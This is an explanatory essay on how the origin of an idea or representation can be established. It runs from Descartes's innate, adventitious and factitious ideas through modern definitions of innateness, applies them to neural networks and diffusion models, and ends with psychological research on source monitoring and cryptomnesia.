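# Innate, Acquired or Constructed: How the Origin of a Representation Can Be Established

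## Three possible origins of an idea

In the Third Meditation of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; AT VII 37–8 in the standard edition), René Descartes sorted his ideas into three classes by where they seemed to come from. His understanding of what a thing is, what truth is and what thought is seemed innate, because it appeared to come from his own nature. Other ideas seemed to come from outside him, such as the noise he was hearing, the sun he saw and the fire he felt. He took the rest, such as sirens and hippogriffs, to be his own inventions. Descartes called the ideas from outside "adventitious", and commentators often call the invented ones "factitious". In plainer English, the three classes are innate, acquired and constructed ideas.

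Descartes withdraws this classification almost as soon as he makes it. Perhaps all his ideas are innate, or all come from outside, or all are invented. "I still have not clearly perceived their true origin", he writes, in Jonathan Bennett's 2004 translation. The doubt is serious because by the Third Meditation he has set aside everything he believed on the strength of his senses. He therefore cannot explain his idea of the fire by pointing to the fire, and has very little to go on besides the ideas themselves.

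Two of the three "perhapses" had a defender within the year. Pierre Gassendi, whose objections Descartes printed with the book, replied that all ideas seem to be adventitious. In *On Meditation Three*, translated by Cottingham (1996), he says that the mind receives ideas through the senses exactly as they are, and then joins, separates, enlarges, shrinks and compares them. Descartes leaned towards innateness. In letters published by Early Modern Texts, he repeated the threefold division to his friend Marin Mersenne on 16 June 1641, then told him on 22 July that every idea involving no affirmation or denial is innate, because the sense organs bring us nothing like it. How strong that claim is depends on what "innate" means, and Descartes sometimes meant only a capacity to form the idea. He also changed how he classified the astronomers' idea of the sun, which makes the sun many times larger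 than the earth. In the *Meditations* he left open whether this idea rests on innate notions or is his own construction, but in the June letter he used it as his example of a constructed idea.

### Representation, content and origin

An idea, in this sense, is a representation, a state of a mind or learned system that stands for something. What it stands for is its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Theory of Ideas* explains that Descartes considers ideas in two ways. As episodes of thinking, the ideas of the sun and of Pegasus are alike, and the mind that has them is enough to explain why both exist. They differ in content, and the three classes (innate, acquired and constructed) sort ideas by where their content comes from. The entry compares an idea to the image of Socrates in a mirror. The image would not exist without the mirror, but only Socrates explains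 why it is an image of Socrates. On this comparison, a complete description of the brain cells active while somebody thinks of the sun would describe only the mirror, and would not explain why the thought is of the sun. The origin of a representation is the causal history that explains why a system has a representation with this content.

The Encyclopedia suggests that the idea of a winged horse gets its content from the ideas of a horse and of a bird. Someone who has seen horses and birds has acquired these parts. Nobody has seen them joined, so a person who joins them in thought constructs the arrangement. But most people who can think of a winged horse met it in a picture or a story, so they acquired an arrangement that someone else had constructed. The idea may also have an innate layer. A horse has a shape, and Descartes held that nobody can conceive of a shape except as the shape of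 something extended in space. He counted the idea of extension as innate. One idea can therefore have acquired parts, a constructed arrangement and an innate framework, and the question of where it came from has no single answer unless it specifies one of these.

Even then the answer is hard to get, because nothing in a finished idea shows where it came from. Descartes observed that his ideas, considered simply as mental events, all seemed to come from inside him in the same way. He asked whether sensations that arrive against his will show an outside source, and concluded that they do not prove one. Memory is often no help either. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines being quite sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens but not remembering ever hearing it, reading it or seeing it on television.

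We also cannot infer an idea's history from its content, since different histories can lead to the same content. Descartes thought that he could have built his ideas of other men, animals and angels from his ideas of himself, bodies and God, even if the world contained no other men, animals or angels. If he was right, a person who has met hundreds of people and a solitary thinker who has met none could have the same idea of a human being.

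Most ideas have several causes. Some recent interpreters of Descartes conclude that the innate idea of extension contributes even to the sensory idea of the sun, which seems the plainest case of an acquired idea, because it presents the sun as having a shape. Marcus (2018) makes a modern, biological version of the point in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, remarking that virtually everyone now accepts that genes and experience work together. Finding a contribution from experience therefore does not rule out an innate one, or vice versa.

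Klement concludes that the causes of most beliefs are unclear even to the people who hold them, and that what little anyone knows about these causes comes from forming hypotheses about which process would best explain the belief, then looking for reasons to prefer that explanation to its rivals.

### What depends on the origin, and what does not

Descartes wanted to know where his ideas came from because he wanted to know whether anything existed besides himself. His idea of a fire would be evidence of a fire if only a fire could have given it to him, but not if he could have produced it himself. He went through his ideas and concluded that he could have supplied the content of all of them except the idea of God.

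Credit for an idea also depends on its origin. In 1641 Descartes was answering charges that he had taken results from other writers without acknowledgement. The charge that bothered him most concerned Gassendi; Descartes denied it and suggested that Gassendi had stolen from him. When two people hold exactly the same result, only its history will show whether one of them took it from the other.

Knowing the origin of an idea partly means knowing which changes in experience would have changed it. Someone who grew up among deer and birds but never saw a horse, even in pictures, would presumably imagine a winged deer instead of a winged horse. If the idea of extension is innate, the same person would still have it.

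An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, as Descartes's two ideas of the sun show. The sensory idea seems to come straight from the sun, and it makes the sun look small. The astronomers' idea is much more accurate, even though it comes less directly from the sun, through reasoning.

Accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, a term that Klement traces to the 1920s or 1930s. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether perception, imagination or a blow to the head produced it. Causal history can still be evidence. A belief formed by looking at a nearby object in broad daylight is probably true, because beliefs formed that way usually are. A bad origin is much weaker evidence that a belief is false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so learning that a belief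 came from the toy removes a reason for holding it but gives no reason to think it false. A 2021 post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy*, adds that origin is irrelevant so long as the believer has some independent justification. Often the believer has none. *The Genetic Fallacy* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People cannot work through the possible continuations themselves, but they trust its moves because they understand how its program searches.

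### Built in, absorbed, composed

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search method, but most AI systems today learn their abilities from examples, and for them the question of origin arises much as it does for a mind. Such a system is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. The network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on a result. A representation in the network is a pattern of activity across its units that stands for something.

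The *architecture* is the layout the designers choose in advance: how many layers the network has, which units connect to which, and which connections must share a weight. *Initialisation* gives the weights their starting values, which are usually random. The *training data* are the examples from which the network learns, and the *training objective* is the score that training tries to improve, for instance how well the network predicts the next word of a text. During training, a program runs some examples through the network, computes the score, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats the process with more examples. The weights store everything the network retains from its data.

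Descartes's classes also apply to neural networks. A representation, or some part or feature of one, is *built in* if it was there before training began, *absorbed* if the network took it from the training data, and *composed* if the network assembled it from simpler parts. The training objective is a little hard to classify, since designers choose it beforehand but it affects the network only through the data. Something is always built in, because even a network with random weights has an architecture. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) likewise points out that both sides of the old dispute over human minds grant the learner some innate dispositions and disagree about what they are.

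Image generators provide a fair counterpart to the winged horse. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that buries its training images in random noise. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and clears it away in steps, and at every step it needs a direction in which to change the picture. Theorists call that direction the score (a different thing from the score that training improves). For a finite set of training images there is an exact formula for the ideal one, which Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, give in a form equivalent to this:

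$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in D}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\right)W_t(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture at time $t$, the sum runs over every image $y$ in the training set $D$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the noisy picture began as the training image $y$. Every training image pulls the picture towards a faded copy of itself, and the more likely sources pull harder. As the picture moves towards one training image, it becomes more likely to have come from that image, so that image's pull grows stronger. A network that met its objective perfectly would therefore return only its training images.

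Real models produce new pictures, so they must fall short of the objective systematically. Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two features of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The first is locality, which means that the output at each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The second is translational equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Both are inductive biases, a term for anything that leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another when the data fit both.

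Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best possible score under each restriction. With equivariance alone, a model can return only shifted copies of its training images. With locality alone, each pixel has its own version of $W_t$ that depends only on the pixel's neighbourhood. Distant parts of a picture can therefore follow different training images, but each patch must keep its original position. With both restrictions, a patch can come from anywhere in any training image, and the model produces a mosaic of patches that fit together where they meet.

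The formulas produce pictures without any training, so Kamb and Ganguli could compare them with the output of trained networks picture by picture. After they calibrated the neighbourhood size at each stage, the median agreement (r², where 1 is perfect) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching architecture on each of four standard image collections. The theory also reproduces a well-known fault of image generators, figures with the wrong number of limbs, and explains it by too much locality late in the process. Agreement is lower, about 0.77 on one collection, for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. The theory therefore explains small convolutional models well but other models only partly. Where it holds, the network absorbs the patches during training, has built-in limits on how they combine, and composes the picture from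 them.

That result first appeared in December 2024, and the claim that locality is built in has since been disputed. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, present evidence that locality in deep diffusion models arises from statistical properties of the images, which would make it absorbed. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still offers the mosaic account as a potential mechanism, but notes that the full formula needs a sum over every patch in the training data. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to. A network whose filters cover only a small neighbourhood has to work locally whatever its data, so the statistics of the images matter most when the architecture lets the network reach further. The two explanations make different predictions about a network of that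 kind. If the data are responsible, training the same architecture on images with a different statistical structure should change the neighbourhood each pixel depends on.

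## What it means to call a representation innate

An AI system has a clear starting point, the beginning of training, and anything it had before then is built in. There is no agreed starting point for a mind, and philosophers and biologists have defined "innate" in ways that make the same representation innate under one definition but not under another.

### Descartes, Locke and Leibniz

Thomas Hobbes, whose objections Descartes also printed with the *Meditations*, argued that a person in dreamless sleep is not thinking and so has no ideas. If an innate idea has to be present all the time, then no idea is innate. Descartes replied that when he called an idea innate, he meant that we have the faculty of summoning it up, not that it is always present.

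Descartes explained this faculty in *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), which he wrote against his former follower Henricus Regius. He says gout is innate in some families because their babies are born with a tendency to contract it, even though they do not suffer from it in the womb. He argues that ideas of colors, sounds and pains are innate too. The sense organs pass on only motions, and no motion in a nerve resembles red, a sound or a pain, so the mind must supply these ideas from its own resources when the motion occurs. Experience provides the occasion for an idea and also leads us to judge that the idea refers to something outside us.

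This begins to merge the three classes. The idea of fire, Descartes's example of an idea from outside, is now an innate idea that something outside triggers. The idea of a siren is put together from ideas of the same kind, so its material is innate too. The classes now differ only in what triggers the faculty, which may be a motion from the senses, the mind's own joining of ideas, or neither.

John Locke attacked innate principles in the first book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Their defenders appealed to universal assent, claiming that everybody agrees to certain truths. Locke answered that such agreement would prove nothing if people could have reached it in some other way, and that it doesn't exist. He took what he thought were the two best candidates, "whatever is, is" and the principle that the same thing cannot both be and not be, and pointed out that small children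 have no thought of either. A defender might say that the child has the principle without being aware of it, but Locke found it close to a contradiction that a truth should be in a mind that has never perceived it. A defender might then retreat to saying that an innate truth is one the mind is *able* to come to know, but that would make everything anybody learns innate, since nobody learns what they are incapable of learning. The defenders' claim was therefore either false or trivial, and Descartes's reply to Hobbes seems to make the trivial version.

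Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished around 1704 but not published until 1765. His main argument was from necessary truths, and he treated universal assent only as a sign of innateness. He responded to the dilemma by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor could carve Hercules or any other figure equally well from a plain block. But if the veins in the block mark out Hercules rather than other figures, then Hercules is in a sense innate in the marble, even though it takes work to uncover the veins and polish away what hides them.

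This answers the charge of triviality well, because the mind is able to form every idea it ever has but need not be disposed towards each of them in this way. The comparison also makes innateness a matter of degree. It leaves open how strongly the veins must favour Hercules and how many different sculptors would have to end up carving him, and much of the modern disagreement is about those two points.

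### Modern definitions and their counterexamples

Locke's dilemma also applies, in a new form, to the obvious modern account of the veins in Leibniz's marble, which is that they are genes. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, point out that no trait develops from genes alone, so no trait is innate if the word means "genetically determined". If it means "genetically influenced", every trait is innate, because genes contribute to all of them.

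Heritability looks more promising because geneticists can measure it. It is the proportion of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences:

$$H^2=\frac{V_g}{V_p}$$

where $V_g$ is the genetic variance and $V_p$ the total variance in the trait. Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, shows why this is the wrong quantity. If everybody in a population has opposable thumbs, $V_p$ is zero and the ratio has no value. If a few people lack thumbs because of a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, the variation is environmental and the heritability of thumbs is very low, though thumbs are about as innate as anything could be. The opposite error is possible too. Ariew describes a hypothetical adoption study in which children's IQ scores rise and fall exactly with those of their biological parents, so that heritability is 1, while the children's average is twenty points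 above their biological parents' and equal to that of the parents who adopted them. The environment has plainly had a large effect. Heritability explains differences between individuals, whereas innateness is supposed to concern how one individual develops.

A simpler definition is that a capacity is innate if and only if it is not learned. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends this under the name of the minimal conception. An obvious complaint is that nobody agrees what learning is. Mameli and Bateson list hypothesis testing, conditioning and the pruning of connections between brain cells among the candidates, and observe that the same change can be learning on one view and not on another. Ritchie thinks that the definition can do without a full theory of learning. It needs only some conditions that every kind of learning must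 meet, and he gives two:

- The input condition: the process receives inputs that the environment causes.
- The rule condition: the process follows some rule for generalising from the information in those inputs.

A process that fails either condition is not learning. Ritchie's best example is the development of binocular vision in mammals. A relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex has layers that connect alternately to the left eye and the right. Chemical signals first mark out the layers roughly. Bursts of spontaneous activity in the retina then refine them, by a rule that depends on which cells are active together. This is a genuine learning rule, but the activity comes from the retina itself rather than from anything the animal sees, so the process fails the input condition and its result is innate. The rule condition excludes *triggering*, in which an experience sets off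 the development of a capacity but contains too little information for the learner to have generalised from it.

These conditions do not settle every case. Mameli and Bateson describe mallard ducklings that become better at recognising the call of adult mallards by hearing the rather different calls they make inside the egg. The ducklings hear these calls as they would hear a sound from outside, but they produce the calls themselves, so it is hard to say whether the environment caused the input.

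The best-known counterexample to the minimal conception is a pill imagined by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology. The pill rearranges the chemistry of the brain so that anyone who swallows it knows Latin. That knowledge is not learned, but hardly anybody would call it innate. In real life, an accident, a tumour or brain surgery can damage part of the prefrontal cortex and leave a person with sociopathic dispositions, which are also neither learned nor innate.

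Ritchie replies that scientists use "innate" to separate what a learner starts with from what it learns, and that within this debate there is no third possibility. He sets the pill aside because it isn't part of what a learner starts with. But this reply works only if someone has already decided which unlearned processes are relevant, and Ritchie leaves that decision to the scientists on each side. So "not learned" excludes a great deal, but it can hardly be the whole definition.

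Fiona Cowie, in *What's Within?* (1999), and Richard Samuels, in *Nativism in Cognitive Science* (2002), developed primitivism, which extends the criterion for innateness from "not learned" to "not psychologically explicable". In Samuels's version, a mental structure is innate if some correct psychological theory posits it but none explains how anyone acquires it, though biology or chemistry may. Cowie called a claim of innateness in this sense "an expression of metatheoretical gloom". Knowledge of Latin gained from a pill would meet this condition, because the pill works by chemistry alone, so Samuels adds that the structure must also arise in the normal course of development.

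Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, object that primitivism defines a fact about organisms by what a science can explain, though no one defines mass or electric charge that way. Primitivists can respond by defining innateness in terms of psychological processes instead of psychological explanations. They then need a firm boundary between psychological and other processes, and Mallon and Weinberg doubt that one exists because psychology and neuroscience now overlap so much. Fodor, for instance, thought that triggering was not a psychological process, but many biologists who study behaviour think it is. The most awkward counterexample for primitivism is adolescent depression, which Ritchie takes from the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi. It is fairly common in normal development and may be explained by low serotonin rather than psychology, but few people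 would call it innate.

For Ariew, a trait is innate, in organisms with a given genetic make-up, to the degree that the developmental pathway leading to it is canalized. He takes the idea from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured development as a set of branching channels and called a channel *canalized* when development, once in it, reaches the same end despite disturbances. This is close to Leibniz's marble, which also allows degrees. Limbs are highly canalized because they develop in all but the harshest environments, while knowledge of French is not, because it depends on very specific experiences.

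One of Waddington's experiments shows how an acquired trait can become innate in later generations. He exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour, and some of them developed a second thorax. He bred from those flies, and after about twenty generations some flies developed the second thorax without ether. Two flies could therefore have the same abnormal body, acquired in one and innate in the other, and nobody could tell them apart by their bodies alone.

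Canalization is a problematic account of innateness because experience can be just as reliable as genes. Almost everyone comes to believe that water is wet, because almost every environment has water in it. Ariew later took a bodily example from Wendler's *Locke's Acceptance of Innate Concepts* (1996), the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, which people typically pick up from food and water. He recognised that a trait can develop reliably either because it is insensitive to the environment or because the environment it depends on never changes, but Mallon and Weinberg argue that his definition does not separate the two. Including stranger environments does not help much. Someone who had drunk only orange juice and never encountered water would presumably lack the belief that water is wet, but that is one environment among a great many, so the belief would still count as very innate. Strange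 environments also make it harder to count having ten fingers as innate, since thalidomide in the womb can prevent it.

Mallon and Weinberg therefore add a condition on how the trait develops. A developmental process is *open* if it would produce a wide variety of traits in different environments, and *closed* if it would produce only a narrow range. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that it would develop across the range of normal environments and its immediate cause is a closed process. Ordinary learning is a very open process because it can give a person any of countless beliefs, so the learned belief that water is wet is not innate. The process that lays out the body is closed, because an extreme environment may stop it from producing legs but will almost never lead it to put them somewhere else. Both conditions are needed. In many reptiles, egg temperature helps determine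 sex. That process has few possible outcomes and may well be closed, but an animal's sex is not innate, because a different temperature would have changed it.

What counts as innate then depends partly on how one counts processes. If "the process that produced the belief that water is wet and nothing else" were a real process, it would be closed and the belief would be innate, whereas if a person's whole development were a single process, it would be open and nothing about the person would be innate. Mallon and Weinberg reply that real processes have an identity apart from their results, for example in a distinct physiological mechanism. They accept that if processes in this sense are not useful to science, innateness isn't either. Noam Chomsky's theory of language, which they mention for another purpose, may be a harder case. It holds that children have a device for acquiring language that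 can produce any of a huge variety of grammars, so the device is a fairly open process. But it also holds that all these grammars share certain principles, which Chomsky's followers regard as the clearest example of innate knowledge. On Mallon and Weinberg's account, these principles are innate only if one can separate a closed process inside the open one.

Elizabeth O'Neill, in *Relativizing Innateness* (2015), defines innateness relative to a named kind of environmental variation instead of searching for one correct range of environments. A trait is innate *with respect to* that variation if its appearance is insensitive to it. In her example of the brown-headed cowbird, as Ritchie reports it, males develop the song of their species even if they have never heard another male sing, but the responses of females influence it. The song is therefore innate with respect to hearing males but not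 with respect to the company of females. The drawback is that every trait is innate with respect to something. Mameli and Bateson had already raised this objection to canalization, since normal limbs would be innate with respect to how much television the mother watched but not with respect to thalidomide. O'Neill's definition allows this, so it can't be used to classify a trait as innate or not until somebody names a variation.

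| Definition of "innate" | Latin from a pill | The male cowbird's song | The belief that water is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare capacity to have it | Innate | Innate | Innate |
| Not learned (Ritchie) | Unlearned, but outside the debate | Innate, except for anything males learn from females' responses | Not innate |
| Psychologically primitive and normal (Samuels) | Not innate, because abnormal | Depends on whether females' influence is a psychological process | Not innate |
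| Canalized (Ariew) | Not innate | Innate to a degree | Highly innate |
| Invariant and from a closed process (Mallon and Weinberg) | Not innate | Depends on how widely the song varies with females' responses | Not innate |
| Insensitive to a named variation (O'Neill) | Innate with respect to hearing Latin, not to taking the pill | Innate with respect to hearing males, not to females' responses | Innate with respect to most differences in upbringing, not to contact with water |

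Only O'Neill's verdict on the cowbird comes from the person who proposed the definition, and the other entries in that column are inferences. The last row is less useful than the others for a yes-or-no answer, but it is the most useful for tracing an origin, because each entry includes an experience that would have made a difference and one that would not.

### Whether to keep the word

Mameli and Bateson examined twenty-six candidate definitions of innateness, including versions of primitivism and canalization. They found problems with all of them but kept eight as scientifically useful. A trait might be innate, for instance, if it reliably appears at a particular stage of life, if it is typical of the species, if it is an adaptation that spread through genetic variation, or if an evolved mechanism protects its development against disturbance.

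They then applied the eight tests to nine traits. Grooming in rats passes all eight, and the human belief that the earth is round passes none. The other seven traits pass some tests and fail others. Ospreys learn to snatch fish from the water through long practice, but the skill is typical of the species, appears at a regular stage and is an adaptation, so it passes several. The belief that water is a liquid also passes some, because it is typical of human beings and hard to dislodge.

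Mameli and Bateson warn that a scientist may establish one of these properties, call the trait innate, and then assume it has the others. In their main example, some evolutionary psychologists argue that a mental structure was useful in the Pleistocene, conclude that it is an adaptation, and infer that it develops in all normal people today. But natural selection can favour a trait without protecting its development against conditions that did not exist at the time.

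Psychologists had this argument earlier about "instinct". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports that over 600 books and articles on instincts appeared in the United States and England between 1900 and 1920, with lists of anywhere from two to 110 human instincts. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap criticized a writer who posited a "pugnacious instinct" and then inferred that war would always be necessary. Zing-Yang Kuo objected in 1921 that the word led psychologists to overlook early experiences that might explain supposedly unlearned acts. His objection matters for questions of origin because people have little reason to investigate a trait's history when a label already seems to explain it.

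Mameli and Bateson would let the evidence decide whether to keep the word "innate". They propose counting how many of the properties each trait has. If most traits have nearly all of them or almost none, "innate" picks out something real, much as "species" does even though biologists define species in several ways. If traits are spread evenly between those extremes, scientists should drop the distinction. Until somebody has done the counting, scientists should name the particular property they mean. Samuels, whom Ritchie cites with approval, answers that a word can have different senses in different sciences without anyone confusing them. That is true, but the people in the examples from evolutionary psychology and from Dunlap did confuse them.

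Mameli and Bateson relied on what they took to be widespread intuitions about innateness and ran no experiments. Paul Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist tested such intuitions in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness* (2009). They gave people with no training in biology short descriptions of birdsong and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the song was innate. The descriptions covered all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features: whether the song a male produces depends on what he heard when young, whether all males of the species sing the same song, and whether the song has a function such as attracting mates. The features contributed separately to people's judgments, so a song could seem fairly innate because it had one of them even if it lacked another.

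If ordinary judgment works like this, that explains why each definition in the table is attractive and also has a counterexample. Defining innateness as insensitivity to the environment captures one feature that people respond to, but a critic can always find a case in which the other features support the opposite judgment. Griffiths, Machery and Linquist took this as a reason to stop refining the definitions. Their experiments concern the everyday concept, though, and scientists can adopt a narrower one. For questions about origin, the narrower concept has to mean something close to "not learned", and it is safest when scientists also say which experiences would have made no difference.

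### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Even a perfect definition of "innate" might not settle the dispute between nativists, who hold that much of the mind is innate, and empiricists, who trace it to experience. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* (2013) that both sides accept that something is innate. People can learn and rocks cannot, so people must start with something that rocks lack. Margolis and Laurence call the set of unlearned capacities from which all learning starts the *acquisition base*, and they think the two sides disagree about what it contains.

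A learning system is *domain-general* if it works on many kinds of subject matter, and *domain-specific* if it serves only one, such as language or other people's thoughts. Empiricists think the acquisition base contains a small number of learning systems, most of them domain-general, while nativists think it contains many, a large share of them domain-specific. These views are two ends of a scale, and a person can take different positions on it for different capacities. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, made much the same distinction in the nineteenth century. He denied that birds build their nests by instinct, which he thought would require innate knowledge "of a very definite kind". He credited them instead with imitation and a simple form of reasoning, and never denied that they inherit these general abilities.

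Ritchie illustrates the proposal with a region on the underside of the human brain that responds more to faces than to scenes and other images. Some researchers hold that it is specialised for faces. Others found that much the same area responds strongly in people with other kinds of visual expertise, and suggest that it serves any category a person knows well, provided the category has suitable visual features. Both sides accept that seeing faces depends on experience, but they disagree about whether the system that learns from this experience is only for faces.

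This describes what scientists argue about better than "innate or learned?" does, but it changes the question by classifying learning systems, whereas Descartes wanted to classify ideas. Suppose a child learns a representation of a face through a system that handles only faces. On Ritchie's conditions the representation is acquired, because it was learned, yet the system may have fixed much of the representation's content before the child saw anybody. "Acquired" is then correct but rather misleading, and we also need to say how much came from experience and how much from the system.

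Robert Long, in *Nativism and Empiricism in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies the dispute to artificial systems by asking how much domain-specific structure they start with. A neural network's acquisition base consists of its architecture, its starting weights, its training objective and the rule that adjusts the weights. Engineers can inspect all of these, as nobody can with a child, but they may still disagree about how domain-specific a given part is. Deep Blue's methods for judging a position were useful only for chess. The small sliding filters of a convolutional network suit pictures and other data in which neighbouring items tend to be related, such as sound, so they fall somewhere between domain-specific and general.

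Whether a representation counts as innate also depends on the chosen starting point. When a company adapts an existing language model to medical questions, earlier training has already shaped the model's weights. The model's representation of a disease may therefore be innate relative to the medical training, even though the model learned it from text earlier.

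## Whether a mind can tell where its own ideas came from

The simplest way to find out where an idea came from would be to ask the person who has it. Descartes's three classes of ideas could be tested this way, because the ideas in each class seem to have a feature that the person can notice. According to the lecture notes *Descartes, Meditations IIIa*, innate ideas are the ones we seem to have had for as long as we can remember, and invented ideas seem to take an effort of imagination. Ideas from outside come whether we want them or not, and only in particular circumstances. Descartes examined this last feature closely and decided that it proves much less than it seems to.

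### The argument from involuntariness

His example is the warmth he feels as he sits by a fire. His reasons for tracing it to the fire make a short argument:

1. I feel warm now whether I want to or not.
2. So my idea of heat does not depend on my will.
3. Whatever does not depend on my will does not depend on me alone.
4. So the idea comes from something other than me, namely the fire.

Descartes adds that nature seems to have taught him to believe this, by which he means only that he has a spontaneous impulse to believe it. He contrasts such impulses with the "natural light", his name for the insight by which he sees, for instance, that he must exist if he is doubting. He has no faculty that could overrule that insight. But his impulses have often pushed him towards the worse choice in moral matters, so he sees no reason to trust this one.

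Dreams are a counterexample to the third step. Their images come without his willing them, yet he has always supposed that they form in him without help from external things. He may therefore have an unknown faculty, distinct from his will, that produces the warmth as well. The lecture notes compare this faculty to digestion, which goes on inside us although we hardly notice or control it. Even the impulse to believe in the fire supports the objection, since it comes from within him and can oppose his will.

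The test is no better for ideas that people can call up at will, because control over when an idea occurs is poor evidence about where its content came from. Someone can picture the Eiffel Tower whenever they choose, but they learned its shape from the tower or from photographs.

Descartes returns to the argument in the Sixth Meditation. By then he believes he has proved that God exists and does not deceive, and that he, as a mind, is only a thinking thing. His power of sensing only receives ideas, so something must have an active power to produce them. That power cannot belong to his mind, because it works without any act of understanding on his part and often against his will. It must therefore belong to a body, to God, or to some creature nobler than a body. God has given him a strong inclination to believe that the ideas come from bodies, and no means of recognising any other source,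 so God would be a deceiver if they came from anywhere else. Descartes concludes that bodies exist, although they may not be exactly as the senses present them.

This argument rules out the unknown faculty by denying that a mind could contain one. It relies heavily on the inclination that was given little weight in the Third Meditation, on the grounds that God guarantees it. A reader who doubts the proof of God, or who thinks that much of the mind works without awareness, still can't rule out the unknown faculty, as in the Third Meditation.

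This defence also changes what "outside" means. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes attributes dreams to movements in the brain, which he considers physical and therefore outside the mind. A dream of a fire and the warmth of a real one then both come from outside in the same sense, so involuntariness cannot distinguish them.

Descartes offers a different test for telling waking from dreaming at the end of the Sixth Meditation. He says that memory never connects our dreams to the rest of our lives as it connects waking experiences. If a man suddenly appeared and then vanished, and Descartes could not see where he had come from or where he went, it would be reasonable to take him for a ghost or a product of the brain. Hobbes objected that somebody might dream that a dream fitted in with the past. Descartes agreed, but replied that the dreamer would recognise the mistake on waking.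 This concedes a good deal, because the dreamer does not have that evidence during the dream.

### How people judge the source of a memory

Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for the processes by which people judge whether a thought was perceived, heard, remembered or imagined. The standard account, *Source Monitoring* (1993) by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, proposes that memories generally have no label for their source. It argues that people work out the source when the question comes up, using features that differ on average between kinds of source.

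Some of these features are sensory, such as the sound of a voice or the colour of a coat. Others concern the place and time, the meaning of what happened, or the emotion that went with it. A memory may also preserve traces of *cognitive operations*, the searching, comparing or picturing a person did as the memory formed. Memories of real events usually have more detail about sensations, place and time than memories of things people imagined, which usually have more traces of mental work.

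People usually judge quickly and approximately, attributing a memory to a source if it has enough of that source's typical features. They can also reason more slowly, for example by asking whether they were ever in the place they seem to remember, much as Descartes would have done with the vanishing man. How much evidence they demand depends on what is at stake, and a witness in court ought to be stricter than somebody telling a story at dinner.

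Because people treat sensory detail as a sign that they perceived something, those who imagine vividly should be prone to remember imagined things as seen. In an experiment that Johnson and three colleagues published in 1979, people saw pictures and imagined them a varying number of times. The more often they had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and the effect was larger in people with vivid imagery.

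People can also be misled when they don't remember making a mental effort. When they wrongly recognise a word that nobody said, they tend to attribute it to another person, presumably because they cannot remember thinking of it. This is similar to the reasoning about the fire and has the same weakness. Lack of effort is a fairly good sign that an idea came from outside, but it is unreliable when the mind produces ideas easily.

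### Taking somebody else's idea for one's own

The opposite error is to mistake another person's idea for a new one or for one's own. Psychologists call this *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied it in the laboratory in *Cryptomnesia* (1989). In their first two experiments, groups of four people took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, and tried not to repeat anything. Afterwards each person had to recall their own items, and then think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. A third experiment replaced the other people with a written list.

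Despite the instructions, participants repeated other people's items in all three tasks, at rates of roughly 3 to 9 percent. They did so more when categories were defined by spelling than by meaning, and they most often repeated items from the person who had spoken just before them. A plausible explanation, based on source monitoring, is that people busy preparing an answer pay little attention to the previous speaker, so they remember the word but not who said it.

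The two later tasks involve different mistakes. A person who lists somebody else's "cello" as his own contribution remembers the word but gets its source wrong, while a person who offers "cello" as a new item may not remember hearing it at all. He could also have thought of the word independently, since the number of well-known instruments is limited, so the raw rate for this task somewhat overstates the borrowing.

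People are more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after working to improve it. Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect, in *Elaboration Inflation* (2006), had people improve ideas that others had suggested earlier. When they later tried to recall their own ideas, they claimed more of the ones they had improved. Picturing the ideas did not have this effect. Improving an idea took mental work, and the memory of that work resembled the memory of inventing one. This is probably the more worrying result outside the laboratory, since several people work on most ideas before anyone publishes them.

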